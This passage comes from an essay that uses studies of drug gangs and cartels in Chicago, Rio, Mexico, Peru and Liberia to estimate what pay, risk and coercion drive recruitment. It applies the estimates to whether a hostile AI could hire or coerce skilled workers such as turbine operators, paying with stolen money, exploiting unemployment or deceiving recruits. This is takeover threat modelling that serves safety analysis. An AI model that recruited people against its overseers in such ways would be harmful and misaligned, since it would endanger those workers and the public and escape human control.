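These examples are famous, so they are a poor sample, and a cartel can end for many reasons besides a shortage of recruits. Medellín, for example, lost a war with the state and its rivals. Still, the examples suggest that individual criminal employers are much less durable than the business they are in. Cocaine kept leaving Colombia after Escobar's death. In Mexico, large cartels often absorb pieces of weaker ones, so a gunman whose cartel disappears may soon be working for another.

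That distinction weakens the recruitment argument's claim that violent employers reliably find workers. The survival of the drug trade is good evidence that some violent employer will find workers, but weaker evidence that any particular one will, because when one cartel fails, another can take over its routes and its men. A hostile AI would be in the position of a single cartel. If its own crews stopped coming to work, other criminals' continued hiring would not help it.

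The cartel equation gives another reason for caution. In the model, police make about 110 arrests a week however many cartels there are, so the other cartels partly protect each one by absorbing some of the arrests. A cartel that faced all those arrests alone, and recruited at the usual rate, would need more than 40,000 members just to replace the people it lost. Mexico's largest cartel has about 30,000. Below the required size, a lone cartel would shrink every week until it was gone.

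A hostile AI would probably attract more police attention than any cartel, and few other targets would divert that attention. But it might not need many members to start, since it could make offers directly to strangers instead of waiting for its workers to bring in their friends. Its recruitment would then depend mainly on what it could offer and how much danger people would accept in return.

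## What violent organizations pay, and for how much risk

For four years, the leader of a Chicago street gang had an officer record each month what the gang earned, spent and paid its members. A former member later gave the records to researchers, and *An Economic Analysis of a Drug-Selling Gang's Finances* (Levitt and Venkatesh, 2000) used them, along with interviews and fieldwork, to work out what each rank earned and how often members died. If pay alone explains why people work for violent employers, the wages in these records should make up for the danger.

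### A Chicago gang's accounts

The gang sold crack cocaine in a twelve-block territory, and in the third year it seized about twelve more blocks from a rival. Its leader had three officers, who handled security, money and drug transport. Below them, 25 to 75 foot soldiers sold the drugs and did much of the fighting. Another 60 to 200 people paid dues in return for protection and status. About 100 such gangs belonged to a larger organization, and their leaders paid it tribute, much like a franchise fee.

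Monthly revenue rose from $18,500 in the first year to $68,400 in the fourth, in 1995 dollars. By then the leader was keeping about $10,900 a month and each officer about $1,100. A foot soldier made $470 for roughly 20 hours of work a week, and in the earlier years he had made $200 or less. Levitt, an economist, and Venkatesh, a sociologist, converted these sums into hourly pay and added an estimate of what leaders and sellers skimmed off the books:

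| Year | Foot soldier | Average, all ranks | Gang leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2.50 | $5.90 | $32.30 |
| 2 | $3.70 | $7.40 | $47.50 |
| 3 | $3.30 | $7.10 | $65.90 |
| 4 | $7.10 | $11.10 | $97.20 |

The average includes the top leaders of the whole organization. Levitt and Venkatesh assumed that a foot soldier could earn about $4 an hour after tax in a legal job, so for most of the period he would have earned more in a fast-food job. At any given time, 40 to 50% of the foot soldiers also had a legal job.

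Over the 42 months with records, a leader, officer or foot soldier in the gang had about a 28% chance of dying violently, or roughly 8% a year. Nationally, about one in 1,000 black males aged 14 to 17 died by homicide each year. The gang was small, so its death rate is probably based on only about a dozen deaths. The average member was also wounded more than twice and arrested almost six times over the 42 months.

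Most of the deaths came during wars with rivals, so the researchers could compare pay in war and peace to see how much extra members earned for the danger. Before the gang expanded, a foot soldier earned about $130 in a peaceful month and $220 in a month of war. War raised his chance of being killed from zero to 1.2% a month. For 1,000 foot soldiers, a month of war would mean $90,000 in extra pay and 12 deaths, or $7,500 per death. Economists make the same calculation for dangerous legal jobs. The result, the implied price of a life, measures how much extra pay people accept for a small added chance of death, not the price at which someone would agree to die.

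Three other comparisons gave implied prices of $26,100, $54,700 and $110,000. The lowest figure is probably too low, because a foot soldier who sat out a war risked punishment. The highest is probably too high, because part of the pay rise it attributes to danger came from the gang's growing business. All four are far below what economists usually find for legal workers in the United States. Levitt and Venkatesh concluded that the small wage premium did not make up for the risk, and that money alone was unlikely to explain why people joined.

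### What experience and violence earn in Rio

One gang's financial records can't show whether its wages were typical. *Living on the Edge* (Carvalho and Soares, 2013) covers many gangs, using interviews with 230 drug gang members in 34 of Rio de Janeiro's favelas (slums). A Brazilian organization, Observatório de Favelas, conducted the interviews in 2004. Its ten interviewers found people through their own contacts, so the sample was not random.

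Gang members earned about $300 a month, 23% more than other young men in the favelas. But they typically worked more than ten hours a day, with about one day off every two weeks. At around 280 hours a month, they made a little over a dollar an hour. If the other young men worked 44 hours a week, they earned more per hour than the gang members.

Within the gangs, pay rose by about 10% with each year of experience and by about 5% with each armed clash a member had taken part in. Members whom the gang had physically punished for breaking its rules earned 17% less, and schooling made no difference to pay. The gangs seem to have rewarded courage and obedience, which are easier to find in recruits than an engineering degree.

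Within two years of the first interviews, 45 of the 230 members were dead, 40 of them killed. Each gunfight a member had been in before his interview raised his chance of dying in that period by two percentage points. Managers, who ran the drug trade in all or part of a favela, earned 90% more than lookouts and others in entry-level jobs and were ten percentage points more likely to die.

The average premium was about $56 a month, or $670 a year. Dividing this by a death rate of about 10% a year implies a price of less than $7,000 per death, little more than two years of legal pay in the favelas. The true figure would be somewhat higher, because young men outside the gangs also faced some danger.

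Drug dealing can pay well, though. A study in Managua, modeled on the Chicago one, found that people in the trade there earned much more than the local median wage. It attributed the difference partly to a less centralized drug trade, in which dealing was more of a specialist job, and partly to differences between the economies of Nicaragua and the United States. This suggests that violent work does not always pay badly. In Chicago, a hierarchy collected much of the money and had many people ready to replace a foot soldier who complained.

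### The Jalisco payroll

On February 26, 2026, the newspaper El Universal reported on what it said was the payroll of Nemesio Oseguera, known as El Mencho, the leader of Mexico's Jalisco New Generation Cartel. Soldiers had fatally wounded him four days earlier. Zissis said in her podcast that the wages were about $140 a week for lookouts and $225 for gunmen, compared with a minimum wage of about $90.

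Outlets largely agree that the gunmen received 4,000 pesos a week, or about $225, but their figures for lookouts vary more. El Universal's *La narconómina de "El Mencho"* gave 3,500 to 4,000 pesos, which would be almost as much as the gunmen earned. Crónica's *La nómina del Mencho* (2026) gave 2,500 to 3,000 pesos. The lowest figure, $113, comes from *El «narco-libro de cuentas» del jefe del cártel de la droga mexicano* (2026), a Financial Times report that the Cámara de Diputados, Mexico's lower house of Congress, circulated in translation. The payroll papers cover several places and dates, so different lookouts may have earned different wages.

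It is also unclear whether some of the reported sums were weekly or monthly. TV Azteca's *¿Cuánto pagaba “El Mencho”?* described wages of 2,000 to 4,000 pesos on one sheet as monthly, but the sheet's heading covered only November 3 to 9. La Silla Rota's *“El Mencho’s” Payroll* reported a combined payroll of 291,000 pesos a month for about 63 guards and helpers. That is roughly 4,600 pesos each, well below the monthly minimum wage, so the total was more likely for one week.

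A more serious problem is that nobody has established where the papers came from. Reporters walked into the leader's unguarded cabin the day after the raid. According to Mexico News Daily's *No tape, no guards*, federal prosecutors later said they could not determine whether the items in press reports had been there, and that intruders had contaminated the scene. La Silla Rota said the army had seized the papers from two properties, while Crónica said the defense ministry had presumably leaked them. SDP Noticias' *FGR halla documentos ligados a presunta ‘narconómina’ en Tapalpa* placed them in cabins a few kilometers away, where the bodyguards stayed. The Financial Times could not independently verify the documents.

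The papers also list expenses such as haircuts, mechanics and a tractor, which makes a forgery seem less likely but does not rule it out. The wages are plausible but low. Prieto-Curiel told Zissis that cartel job advertisements on social media offered about $11,000 to $18,000 a year, compared with about $7,200 for a lookout on the payroll. Recruiters may exaggerate, and the advertisements may have been for more dangerous jobs.

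The gunmen's pay looks modest even compared with legal armed work. About 134,000 state and municipal police officers in Mexico earn less than 15,000 pesos a month, according to El Imparcial's *CJNG pagaba 16 mil pesos al mes a pistoleros* (2026), while a gunman on the payroll made 16,000 in four weeks. That may help explain why police officers take bribes, but it also means the cartel was not offering most recruits high pay.

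### The price of a lookout's risk

A lookout who earns $140 a week instead of $90 gains $50 a week, or $2,600 a year. In the participation condition, his implied price is the loss *L* at which he would be just willing to join, if he cared only about pay and the chance of being killed:

*L* = (*w* − *u*) / *p*

In the cartel model described earlier, about 6,500 of roughly 170,000 cartel members were killed in 2021, or about 3.8%. Dividing $2,600 by 3.8% gives about $68,000, which is less than 15 years of pay at the minimum wage. Economists' estimates of the same figure for people in legal work in Mexico vary widely, from a few hundred thousand dollars to more than a million, so the lookout seems to accept danger for much less money than they do.

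However, the 3.8% is an average for everyone from poppy growers to gunmen. A lookout may well face less danger than that, as entry-level members did in Rio. Nobody has published death rates by job for Mexican cartels, so the best one can do is try several:

| Added risk of death per year | Lookout (premium $2,600) | Gunman (premium $7,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $260,000 | $700,000 |
| 3.8%, the average in the cartel model | $68,000 | $185,000 |
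| 8%, as in the Chicago gang | $33,000 | $88,000 |
| 10%, as in the Rio survey | $26,000 | $70,000 |

If lookouts face an added 1% risk of death, their pay for that risk is roughly in line with the lower estimates for legal workers and needs little explanation. If gunmen die as often as foot soldiers did in Chicago, they are paid very little for the risk they take.

The price depends on the legal wage as much as on the risk. If the lookout could earn $120 a week legally, his premium would be about $1,000 a year and the price at average risk would drop to $27,000. If he instead earned the 4,000 pesos that El Universal reported for some lookouts, the price would be the same as the gunman's.

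The premium also has to cover the risk of prison. In the model, police arrested a little over 3% of members in 2021, and Prieto-Curiel estimates that they serve about eight years on average. If the lookout counts a prison term as the loss of eight years' minimum wages, about $37,000, the risk of prison costs him about $1,250 a year. That leaves $1,350 of the premium to pay for the risk of being killed. At average risk, the implied price falls from $68,000 to about $35,000.

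### Why people accept so little

Foot soldiers may be working for the chance of promotion as well as the wage. Levitt and Venkatesh compared the gang to a tournament, in which many people work for little because a few of them will win a great deal. The larger organization had about 3,000 foot soldiers, about 100 gang leaders and 16 top leaders. One foot soldier explained, "I figure I got a chance to move up." In the final year, a gang leader earned about 14 times as much per hour as a foot soldier.

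A foot soldier had to survive long enough to be promoted, and at a death rate of 8% a year, about a third of those who stayed would die within five years. Levitt and Venkatesh called the prospect of riches the main economic reason for joining, but still found the returns low for the danger.

The reward for promotion looks smaller in the other two places. Rio's managers earned less than twice as much as lookouts. Crónica reported that a local commander on the Jalisco payroll earned 6,000 pesos a week, only 50% more than a gunman. The regional bosses presumably made far more, and the papers don't show how often a gunman became one. Still, a recruit who looked only at his immediate superiors' pay would have seen little worth risking his life for.

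Recruits may also underestimate the danger. A lookout who thinks the job adds a 1% risk of death, when it really adds 3.8%, would accept a wage that seems to put a price of $260,000 on his life, when the true price is about $68,000. Levitt and Venkatesh noted that overoptimism could have this effect, but their evidence suggests foot soldiers knew a good deal about the danger. Before the expansion, their pay rose by almost 70% during wars, and one said he would need more money because it "ain't worth my time" to stand outside while gangs were shooting. Killings are also hard to miss in cartel towns, though a new recruit might know about them and still think he would be careful or lucky.

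Age probably matters too. In the Rio survey, 58% had started working for a gang between the ages of 13 and 15, another 8% had started younger, and fewer than 2% had started after 18. Carvalho and Soares suggest that poor self-control, or overvaluing immediate rewards, may help explain a decision to join that makes little sense financially. Members with aggressive or unruly personalities were also more likely to die. If cartels and gangs get cheap labor partly because teenagers are reckless, an employer that needs trained electricians in their thirties or forties won't have that advantage.

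The participation condition also allows for rewards other than money, and these seem to be substantial. Prieto-Curiel told Zissis that lookouts also get food, transportation, uniforms and the feeling of belonging to a fraternity. If these were worth $4,000 a year to a recruit, his total premium would be $6,600 and the implied price at average risk would rise to about $174,000. Wages alone would then understate how much he values his life.

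The Chicago gang gave its members status, protection and companionship, and paid up to $5,000 toward a dead foot soldier's funeral and his family's support, about three years of his wages. Its leaders considered this an obligation to people they had known all their lives. Members absorbed from the defeated rival gang got much less. The Jalisco cartel also spent money on its neighbors. Mexico News Daily reported that the payroll papers listed 2.6 million pesos, about $147,000, in one month for Christmas lunches, parties and other community expenses, along with smaller sums for a stroke patient and someone's dialysis. Such gifts could make a lookout's job respectable, or at least easier for his family to accept.

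The Rio gang members said they joined mainly to make a lot of money and to support their families, and half said they would quit if they could earn a lot doing something else. But about half had joined through a friend or relative, and some gave their connection to other members as a reason for staying. People may find it easier to name money than friendship as a motive, and the survey can't separate the two.

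Comparing the pay of hired fighters and members in the Chicago accounts gives a rough idea of what belonging to the gang is worth. During wars, the gang hired outsiders, called warriors, to guard drug-selling spots, hold the front line and carry out drive-by shootings. Each cost about $2,000 a month, nine times what a foot soldier earned in a month of war before the expansion. Warriors probably had more experience and took greater risks, so belonging doesn't account for the whole difference. But they also had no prospect of running the gang and no reason to expect it to pay for their funerals. Before it expanded, the gang spent about $3,600 on warriors in an average month of war, enough for fewer than two. As its territory grew, it relied more on its own members.

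A warrior's pay is probably a better guide than a foot soldier's to what a hostile AI would have to offer. Its workers would be strangers who gained no standing among their friends from the job, and most would have to be skilled adults. The AI could pay somewhat less if it hired only people who were unusually willing to do the work. This kind of selection probably lowers pay for Mexican cartels, which hire only a tiny share of young men. It is hard to explain the Chicago foot soldiers the same way, because they made up about a quarter of the men aged 16 to 22 in their neighborhood.

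Yet a wealthy employer might be able to afford even an ordinary price for danger. Suppose a technician prices risk at $500,000 per expected death and believes that working for the AI adds 4% a year to his chance of being killed. He would want another $20,000 a year, and 1,000 technicians like him would want $20 million a year in total. A street gang couldn't pay that, but an AI capable of stealing billions could. The AI would have more trouble hiring people like those in the Zurich experiment who refused the dishonest job at every wage offered, because they weren't objecting to danger.

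## Whether people join because they lack alternatives

In a 2016 interview with the actor Sean Penn, Joaquín Guzmán, the former leader of the Sinaloa Cartel, said he entered the drug trade at 15, growing poppies and marijuana, because there were no jobs where he lived and he had no other way to buy food. If that is true of most recruits, cartels depend on people who have few other ways to earn a living, and a similar employer would struggle to hire people who already have good legal jobs.

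Comparing rich and poor towns can't show whether he was right. A poor town may also have corrupt police or lie on a smuggling route. Gang wars drive legal employers away, so crime can cause poverty as well as result from it. Economists therefore look for distant events that changed local jobs or prices, such as bad weather in the American Midwest, and compare the places most affected with those barely affected.

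### Factory jobs and cartel killings

In *The Violent Consequences of Trade-Induced Worker Displacement in Mexico*, Dell, Feigenberg and Teshima (2018) estimated how job losses caused by Chinese competition changed the number of killings in 520 urban municipalities between 2007 and 2010. As Chinese exports to the United States grew, Mexican factories that made the same goods lost business, and towns that specialized in those goods suffered more. They predicted how much the competition would hurt each town from what its workers made at the start and what China was already exporting, so later events in the town, such as a gang war, could not affect the prediction.

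Losing about five factory jobs for every 100 nonfarm workers, a drop of one standard deviation, raised the yearly rate of drug-related killings by 5.4 per 100,000 people. The average rise in those years was 15 per 100,000. The estimate is uncertain, with a standard error of 3.2. But job losses also raised the homicide rate between 1998 and 2003, when violence was falling, and over the longer period from 1998 to 2013. The towns that lost jobs after 2007 had not been growing more violent than others during the previous 15 years.

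Where no drug gang operated at the start, job losses had no effect on killings. In towns with a major cartel, the same fall in employment added about 30 drug-related killings per 100,000, although that estimate is less precise. Losing the kind of factory jobs held by young men with little schooling added about 12 killings per 100,000, compared with 5 for other factory jobs.

Dell and colleagues explain these results through the price of labor. Lookouts are the largest group of cartel employees, and they have to know the area, so a cartel can't easily bring them in from elsewhere. When factories close, lookouts become cheaper to hire and a smuggling route through the town becomes more profitable, so rival cartels fight for it. Cocaine seizures rose in the same towns, which supports this account. But nobody counted recruits, so killings could have risen because existing members fought harder,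 even if few laid-off workers joined.

Unemployment seems to have led to violence only where a cartel was already present to offer work. A hostile AI could offer work online in any town, so it might benefit from job losses even where no gang operates.

Cartels can also become more violent without workers becoming poorer. *The downside of NAFTA?* (2026), a post on the blog Marginal Revolution, quotes the abstract of a study of Mexico's free trade agreement with the United States and Canada. After the agreement took effect in 1994, homicides along likely smuggling routes rose by 2.1 per 100,000 people, or 26% of the earlier average. The researchers attribute the rise to higher trafficking profits and report that changes in workers' legal opportunities cannot explain it.

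### When maize stopped paying

A farmer who owns land can switch to an illegal crop within a season, while factory workers who lose their jobs may need months to find a cartel to work for, or may never look for one. In *From Maize to Haze*, Dube, García-Ponce and Thom (2015) studied what Mexican farmers did when the price of maize fell by 59% between 1990 and 2005. To separate the effect of the price from the effects of events in Mexico, they used only price changes they could trace to weather in the US Corn Belt and to exports from China, Argentina and France. They compared municipalities with better and worse land for maize, using data on 2,296 of them over 21 years.

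Nobody records illegal harvests, so the researchers measured how much marijuana and poppy the authorities destroyed. They estimate that the fall in the price of maize led to 12% more marijuana eradication and 4.7% more poppy eradication in places with very good maize land than in places with poor maize land. The effect was larger far from army and police stations, which suggests that soldiers weren't just destroying more plants where it was convenient. Where farmers grew few other legal crops, the effect was about a third larger for marijuana and more than twice as large for poppies. This is fairly direct evidence that farmers' alternatives mattered.

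The response was modest for such a large loss of income. Total marijuana eradication in these municipalities more than quadrupled over the same period, from about 5,300 hectares to 23,400, so other causes probably mattered more. But comparing places can't detect an effect that lower prices had on all of them equally, so the true effect may be larger.

The drop in price also made a cartel about ten percentage points more likely to operate in a municipality with very good maize land than in one with poor land. On average, only about 6% of municipalities had a cartel in a given year. Killings rose too, although the data on them cover only four years. Dube and colleagues think this happened because territory became more profitable and so more worth fighting over, not because more farmers became gunmen. They assume that a cartel is the only buyer of drug crops in its territory, so it can pay farmers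 less when their legal income falls.

Workers' poor alternatives can therefore help a violent employer even if it hires nobody new, because it can pay the same people less. A hostile AI with billions of stolen dollars would care less about saving on wages than about finding enough people willing to work for it.

### Children who learned the cocaine trade

In Peru, illegal work became more attractive while legal work stayed much the same. After Colombia began spraying coca fields from the air in 1999, coca prices rose, and production doubled in the Peruvian districts best suited to the crop. In *Making a Narco*, Sviatschi (2022) studied what happened to children who were 11 to 14 when prices were high, the ages at which many Peruvian children leave school. She compared them with people born in the same districts in other years, and with people of the same age from districts that grew little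 or no coca.

When coca prices doubled, the share of children in that age group who worked rose by 12 percentage points in coca districts. School dropout rates rose by 26% in areas with a lot of coca. As adults, children who had lived through high prices at those ages were about 30% more likely to be in prison. This estimate comes from nearly 24,000 groups of people born in the same district in the same year. High prices at younger or older ages had no clear effect.

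Sviatschi argues that the children had learned a trade, including how to turn coca into cocaine and whom to sell it to. Children who worked more because the price of a legal product had risen were no more likely to end up in prison. Nor were children from districts where most of the coca was sold legally for medical and religious use. The additional prisoners had mostly committed drug and violent crimes, whereas lost schooling alone would probably have increased theft as well.

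Whether people join can depend on the options their parents had ten years earlier, so higher wages for adults may come too late. A program that paid parents in coca-growing areas to keep their children in school reduced both child labor and coca cultivation. A hostile AI would be unlikely to gain workers this way, because it would need people who had already learned a legal trade and might not have ten years to train children.

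### Paying men to stay out of a war

These studies infer people's choices from prices and prison records. *Can Employment Reduce Lawlessness and Rebellion?* (Blattman and Annan, 2016) instead reports an experiment with men at unusually high risk of joining an armed group. According to J-PAL's *The Impact of Employment on High-Risk Men in Liberia*, the sample was 1,123 ex-fighters and other men affected by war, in 138 communities. The program offered farm training, counseling, and the supplies needed to start farming.

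Fourteen months after the program ended, men who had accepted the offer were doing more farm work, earning more from it, and spending fewer hours on illegal activities. A war had broken out in a neighboring country, and recruiters were looking for mercenaries. An earlier version of the paper, from 2014, reports that men in the program were 24% less engaged with these recruiters. Most of the contact therefore continued, and the figure measures contact with recruiters rather than enlistment.

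The men who had not received their supplies and were expecting a cash payment later reduced their illegal and mercenary activities the most. Training without supplies seemed to do little. Blattman and Annan conclude that small changes in the rewards for peaceful work affect how many men do illegal or mercenary work, and that future and continuing rewards matter most.

A future payment can do more to keep a man from fighting than one he has already received. In a hypothetical example, a man can earn $600 from a season of farming, and a recruiter offers him $1,000 to fight. The danger and his moral objections reduce the value of that offer to $700, so he goes. If he has already received $150 in cash, he still goes, because he keeps the cash either way. If he will receive the $150 only by being at home after the harvest, staying is worth $750, so he stays. Seed and tools fall between the two,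 because he can profit from them only if he is there to use them.

Skilled workers usually have much more to lose by working for an enemy. An electrician may have a pension, a professional license and a house in the town where he works, and he could lose all of them. If a government offers bonuses for refusing such work, it could give him still more to lose by paying them in installments. But a deferred payment is worth little to someone who expects the government to lose. A hostile AI that seemed to be winning would therefore make the government's promises less persuasive, even if nobody trusted the AI's promises.

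### Why better alternatives don't end recruitment

In each of these studies, the response came from people who were close to indifferent between legal and illegal work. Suppose a violent employer has 1,000 recruits. For 200 of them, the job is worth up to $1,000 a year more than their best legal alternative, and for the other 800 it is worth more than that. If legal earnings rise by $1,000, the 200 leave and the 800 stay. Some of the 800 may be very well paid, while others want revenge or have brothers in the group, and no change in legal wages will affect those motives. The employer can also raise its pay and replace the 200.

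About 60% of the young men Carvalho and Soares studied in Rio's gangs had held a legal job before joining. Those with better opportunities outside the gang were more likely to leave it.

Mexico has tried to improve the alternatives on a large scale. Zissis reported that the government spends almost $9 billion a year on social programs, and that these can prevent some recruitment, especially if they give vulnerable young people access to education and jobs. The claim about recruitment comes from the model of cartel pay described earlier, so it is weaker evidence than the Liberian experiment. Prieto-Curiel told her that the money is badly targeted. The richest 10% of Mexicans receive 12% of it and the richest 30% receive 33%, roughly what they would get if the government divided it equally. He would rather the government spend enough on a vulnerable 14-year-old to make the cartel's offer unattractive.

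The government would have to spend far more to raise legal incomes than the cartels would to keep their advantage. Prieto-Curiel estimated that cartels offer at least $2,000 a year more than legal wages and benefits, and that Mexico has about 17 million men of recruitment age. Paying each of them $2,000 would cost $34 billion a year, nearly four times what Mexico now spends on social programs. The cartels could cancel the effect by paying each of their 175,000 members another $2,000, at a total cost of $350 million. The government would spend about 97 times as much because it would also be paying millions of men who were never going to join. If it could identify the 500,000 at greatest risk, it would spend only about three times as much as the cartels.

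Paying workers to refuse is more practical for the government when the workers are skilled. In the earlier example of 1,000 turbine operators, of whom a hostile AI needs 100, a bonus of $50,000 for each operator who refuses would cost at most $50 million. If the operators thought there was only an even chance that the AI would pay, it would have to add $100,000 to each of its 100 offers to offset the bonus, for a total of $10 million. The government would spend only five times as much as the AI, and it would not have to guess which operators were tempted.

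### The young men who never join

Most poor young men do not work for cartels. Even if all 175,000 members were men of recruitment age, they would be about 1% of the 17 million men that age. If all of them came from the poorest fifth, about 95% of that fifth would still not be members. Poverty may make joining more likely, but it isn't enough on its own.

The share can be much higher in one neighborhood. In the Chicago gang's territory, about a quarter of the young men were foot soldiers. Most of the young men there did not sell drugs or fight for the gang, even though it was recruiting and legal jobs paid badly.

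In the groups Sviatschi studied, fewer than 5 in 1,000 people on average were in prison, so a 30% increase would bring the number to about 6 in 1,000. Prison records miss people who work in the trade without being caught or who have already served their sentences. But even if there were ten such people for each prisoner, more than 93% of those who grew up with high coca prices would have stayed out of the trade.

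Nobody knows how many of the people who stayed out had refused an offer. Many probably never received one, especially in cities with few cartel members. A man might also turn a cartel down because he feared death or prison, and then accept a safer job from an equally violent employer. The low participation rates fit the withdrawal argument, but they do not show how many people would refuse on principle to work for a hostile AI.

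### If legal work disappeared

Mass unemployment would help a hostile employer by worsening the alternatives of millions of people at once. It would probably also reduce the extra pay needed to overcome their moral objections, since a man who can't feed his children needs each dollar more than someone with savings does. The unemployment could last a long time. In an interview with the American Economic Association, Dell said that the costs of adjusting to trade can last for decades.

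How much a lack of alternatives would help a hostile AI recruit depends on how many people were already willing. If turbine operators were as likely to join the AI as Mexican men are to join cartels, a 30% increase, like the increase in imprisonment in Peru, would raise the number of recruits from 11 to 14, far short of the 100 the AI needs. If 80 operators were already willing, the same increase would give it 104. The shocks in these studies were fairly mild, and a collapse of the legal economy might have a much larger effect.

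An AI could cause unemployment by automating jobs, but the people who lost work would mostly be those whose jobs machines can already do. The AI would still need the people machines could not replace, and legal employers would want them for the same reason. Automation alone might therefore give a hostile AI plenty of willing couriers and guards while making engineers more expensive to hire.

A war or a financial collapse could put even engineers with scarce skills out of work. If attacks closed most of a region's factories and power stations, the AI's own plant might be the only employer nearby that could use turbine operators' skills and still had money and food. A government could counter this by moving the operators and their families to a region where the power stations were still running, as long as it controlled the roads.

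## Forced and tricked recruits

Some people who work for cartels never agreed to. Others agreed to a different job, such as guarding a warehouse, and found out who had hired them only when they could no longer leave. A violent employer can threaten to kill someone's child, which may work even on people like those in the Zurich experiment who refused the dishonest job at every wage.

Criminal organizations can therefore use fear and fraud to fill jobs that they can't fill by offering money. But workers recruited this way won't necessarily do good work, which a hostile AI would need from its engineers.

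### The Izaguirre ranch

Mexico's best-known case of forced recruitment is the Izaguirre ranch in Teuchitlán, Jalisco, 58 kilometers from Guadalajara. In September 2024 the National Guard raided the ranch, arrested ten people and found a man's body. Press accounts put the number of captives freed at two (Info7, *FGR descarta incineración masiva en Rancho Izaguirre, Jalisco*, 2026), at least ten (Noroeste, *Confirma FGR que Rancho Izaguirre operó como centro de reclutamiento y adiestramiento*, 2026) or 36 (N+, *Modifican Sentencia de 10 de los Involucrados por el Rancho Izaguirre*).

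Six months later, on March 5, 2025, Guerreros Buscadores de Jalisco, a group that searches for missing people, entered the ranch after an anonymous tip. According to Infobae's *Rancho Izaguirre cumple un año hoy* (2026), the searchers found hundreds of clothes, shoes and backpacks, along with training structures and what looked like burned human remains. The official inventory listed more than 1,800 items.

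Many of the recruits had answered job advertisements. Recruiters on TikTok and in bus stations promised young men well-paid jobs as security guards. Azteca Noticias' *A un año del horror* (2026) put the advertised pay at 4,000 to 12,000 pesos a week, or about $225 to $675. Gunmen on the Jalisco payroll earned the lowest of these figures, so recruiters who offered that much were lying more about the work and the danger than about the money.

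El Financiero's *¿Hubo una incineración masiva en el Rancho Izaguirre?* (2026) reports that cartel members took recruits' phones and belongings on the drive from a meeting point to the ranch, where the recruits trained with weapons and practiced tactics. Infobae reports the prosecutors' claim that the cartel killed those who failed its tests and sent the others to armed cells in states such as Zacatecas. According to Mexico News Daily's *Alleged CJNG recruiter and 2 police arrested in Izaguirre Ranch*, Mexico's security minister cited an arrested recruiter's testimony that people who resisted the training or tried to escape were beaten and tortured.

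The cartel seems to have had help keeping people there. Federal prosecutors accuse the town's mayor at the time of taking 70,000 pesos a month (about $3,900) and using municipal police, patrol cars and weapons to protect the ranch and stop escapes. If they are right, the cartel got a police guard for about what it paid four gunmen, because taxpayers already paid the officers' wages.

### What the courts decided and what people still dispute

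In July 2025 a Jalisco court sentenced each of the ten men arrested in the raid to 141 years in prison for homicide and aggravated disappearance. N+ reported that an appeals court cut this to 131 years, ruling that the two crimes could not both apply to the same victim. A separate federal case continues. In October 2026 a judge near Mexico City transferred a challenge by eight of the accused, including two former police officers, to a court in Jalisco, according to Semanario ZETA's *Juez del Estado de México declina amparo a Jalisco por Rancho Izaguirre* (2026).

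Federal prosecutors concluded in March 2026 that the cartel had used the ranch for forced recruitment and training and attracted victims with false job offers. A year earlier, the attorney general had said it was "absolutely proven" that the ranch had been used for recruitment and training since 2021, according to an AP report in Newsday.

The dispute is about how many people died there. Searchers believe the cartel killed and burned recruits at the ranch. According to Mexico News Daily (2025), the attorney general said that some of the remains showed signs of cremation, but that soil tests found no sign of burning on the property. Noroeste reported that by March 2026, with about 64% of the site processed, investigators had found two bone fragments, both from the same unidentified man.

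On October 10, 2026, the Italian broadcaster RAI showed an interview with a masked man who said he had been a gunman for the cartel. He claimed that the cartel had killed more than 500 people at the ranch and that he had burned 250 of them (La Razón, *FGR rechaza incineración masiva en el Rancho Izaguirre, en Jalisco*, 2026). Four days later, prosecutors called this false and said they had now processed 92% of the site. The searchers replied that they knew nothing about it because prosecutors had shared no progress with them (Díaz, *Guerreros Buscadores de Jalisco responde a la FGR por versión sobre incineración*, 2026).

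An anonymous man's interview is weak evidence that hundreds died, but state authorities handled the site so badly that the official findings are also weak evidence that few did. The National Human Rights Commission found that thieves took three of the seven seized vehicles while state prosecutors were guarding the ranch, Noroeste reported. The state's forensic institute also waited about six months to compare biological samples with the DNA of missing people's relatives.

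El Financiero wrote that most recruits did not survive the tests. If so, the cartel had to trick more than two people for every gunman it gained.

The practice continued after the ranch case. In August 2026, another search group reported burned clothing and bloodstains at a possible training camp in Tlajomulco, also in Jalisco (Ortiz, *Desde ropa quemada a manchas de sangre*, 2026). In September, El Financiero's *Reclutaban jóvenes para el CJNG* (2026) reported ten-year sentences for a woman and two municipal police officers who had recruited two young men to hand over to a cell of the same cartel.

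### How many recruits are forced

Nobody has a reliable estimate of the share of cartel recruits who join by force or deception, and the 2023 membership model does not separate them from other recruits. If most recruits join through friends and relatives, as the model assumes, much recruitment needs no abduction, though friends and relatives can also deceive recruits.

The shoes at the ranch allow a very rough estimate of how many recruits it took in. Azteca Noticias counted about 400 pairs, and Infobae reported more than 100. If 400 recruits left them there between early 2021 and the raid, the ranch took in a little over 100 people a year, or about 0.6% of the roughly 19,000 people the cartels recruit annually. The cartels would need around 80 such camps to supply half their recruits this way. The true intake may have been much larger, since some recruits presumably left in their own shoes.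 Some of the people who trained there may also have come willingly.

### Why abductors take the young

Rebel armies have abducted recruits on a larger scale, and Beber and Blattman (2013), in *The Logic of Child Soldiering and Coercion*, asked why so many of those recruits are children. In their model, a rebel leader chooses whom to recruit and how much to rely on rewards or punishment, and the recruit decides whether to obey or try to escape. Punishment keeps recruits obedient, but it can also reduce the leader's support among local people or foreign backers. Beber and Blattman assume that children are worse fighters than adults.

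The main result is that a leader prefers children only if they are easier to intimidate, indoctrinate or misinform. Suppose an adult's fighting is worth $1,000 a month to the leader, and he will desert unless he gets $900 in food, pay and loot. A 14-year-old's fighting is worth $600, but he believes that deserters always die, so he stays for $200. The leader gains $400 from the boy and only $100 from the man. If the boy learned that most deserters get home safely, he might want $550 to stay, and the leader would gain more from the man.

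Beber and Blattman surveyed former recruits of the Lord's Resistance Army, a Ugandan rebel group that abducted tens of thousands of young people, and found that children were easier to manipulate.

In the example, the boy's mistaken belief saves the leader $350 a month and lets him use fewer guards. A captor who takes a recruit's phone makes such beliefs harder to correct. But in the model, an employer that needs experienced adults is worse off, because they are harder to fool about their chances. A hostile AI might deceive adults better than a rebel commander can, especially if it controlled everything they read and heard. It still couldn't get skilled workers, such as turbine operators, by abducting 14-year-olds.

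### Inside the scam compounds

In Southeast Asia, criminal groups hold adults in guarded scam compounds and make them do office work. The workers contact strangers online and defraud them, often by feigning romance and then recommending a fake investment. *A Wicked Problem* (2026), a report by the UN human rights office (OHCHR), cites an estimate of at least 300,000 workers from 66 countries. An earlier UN report estimated that 120,000 or more people in Myanmar and about 100,000 in Cambodia might be held in such work, according to the UNOG Newsroom.

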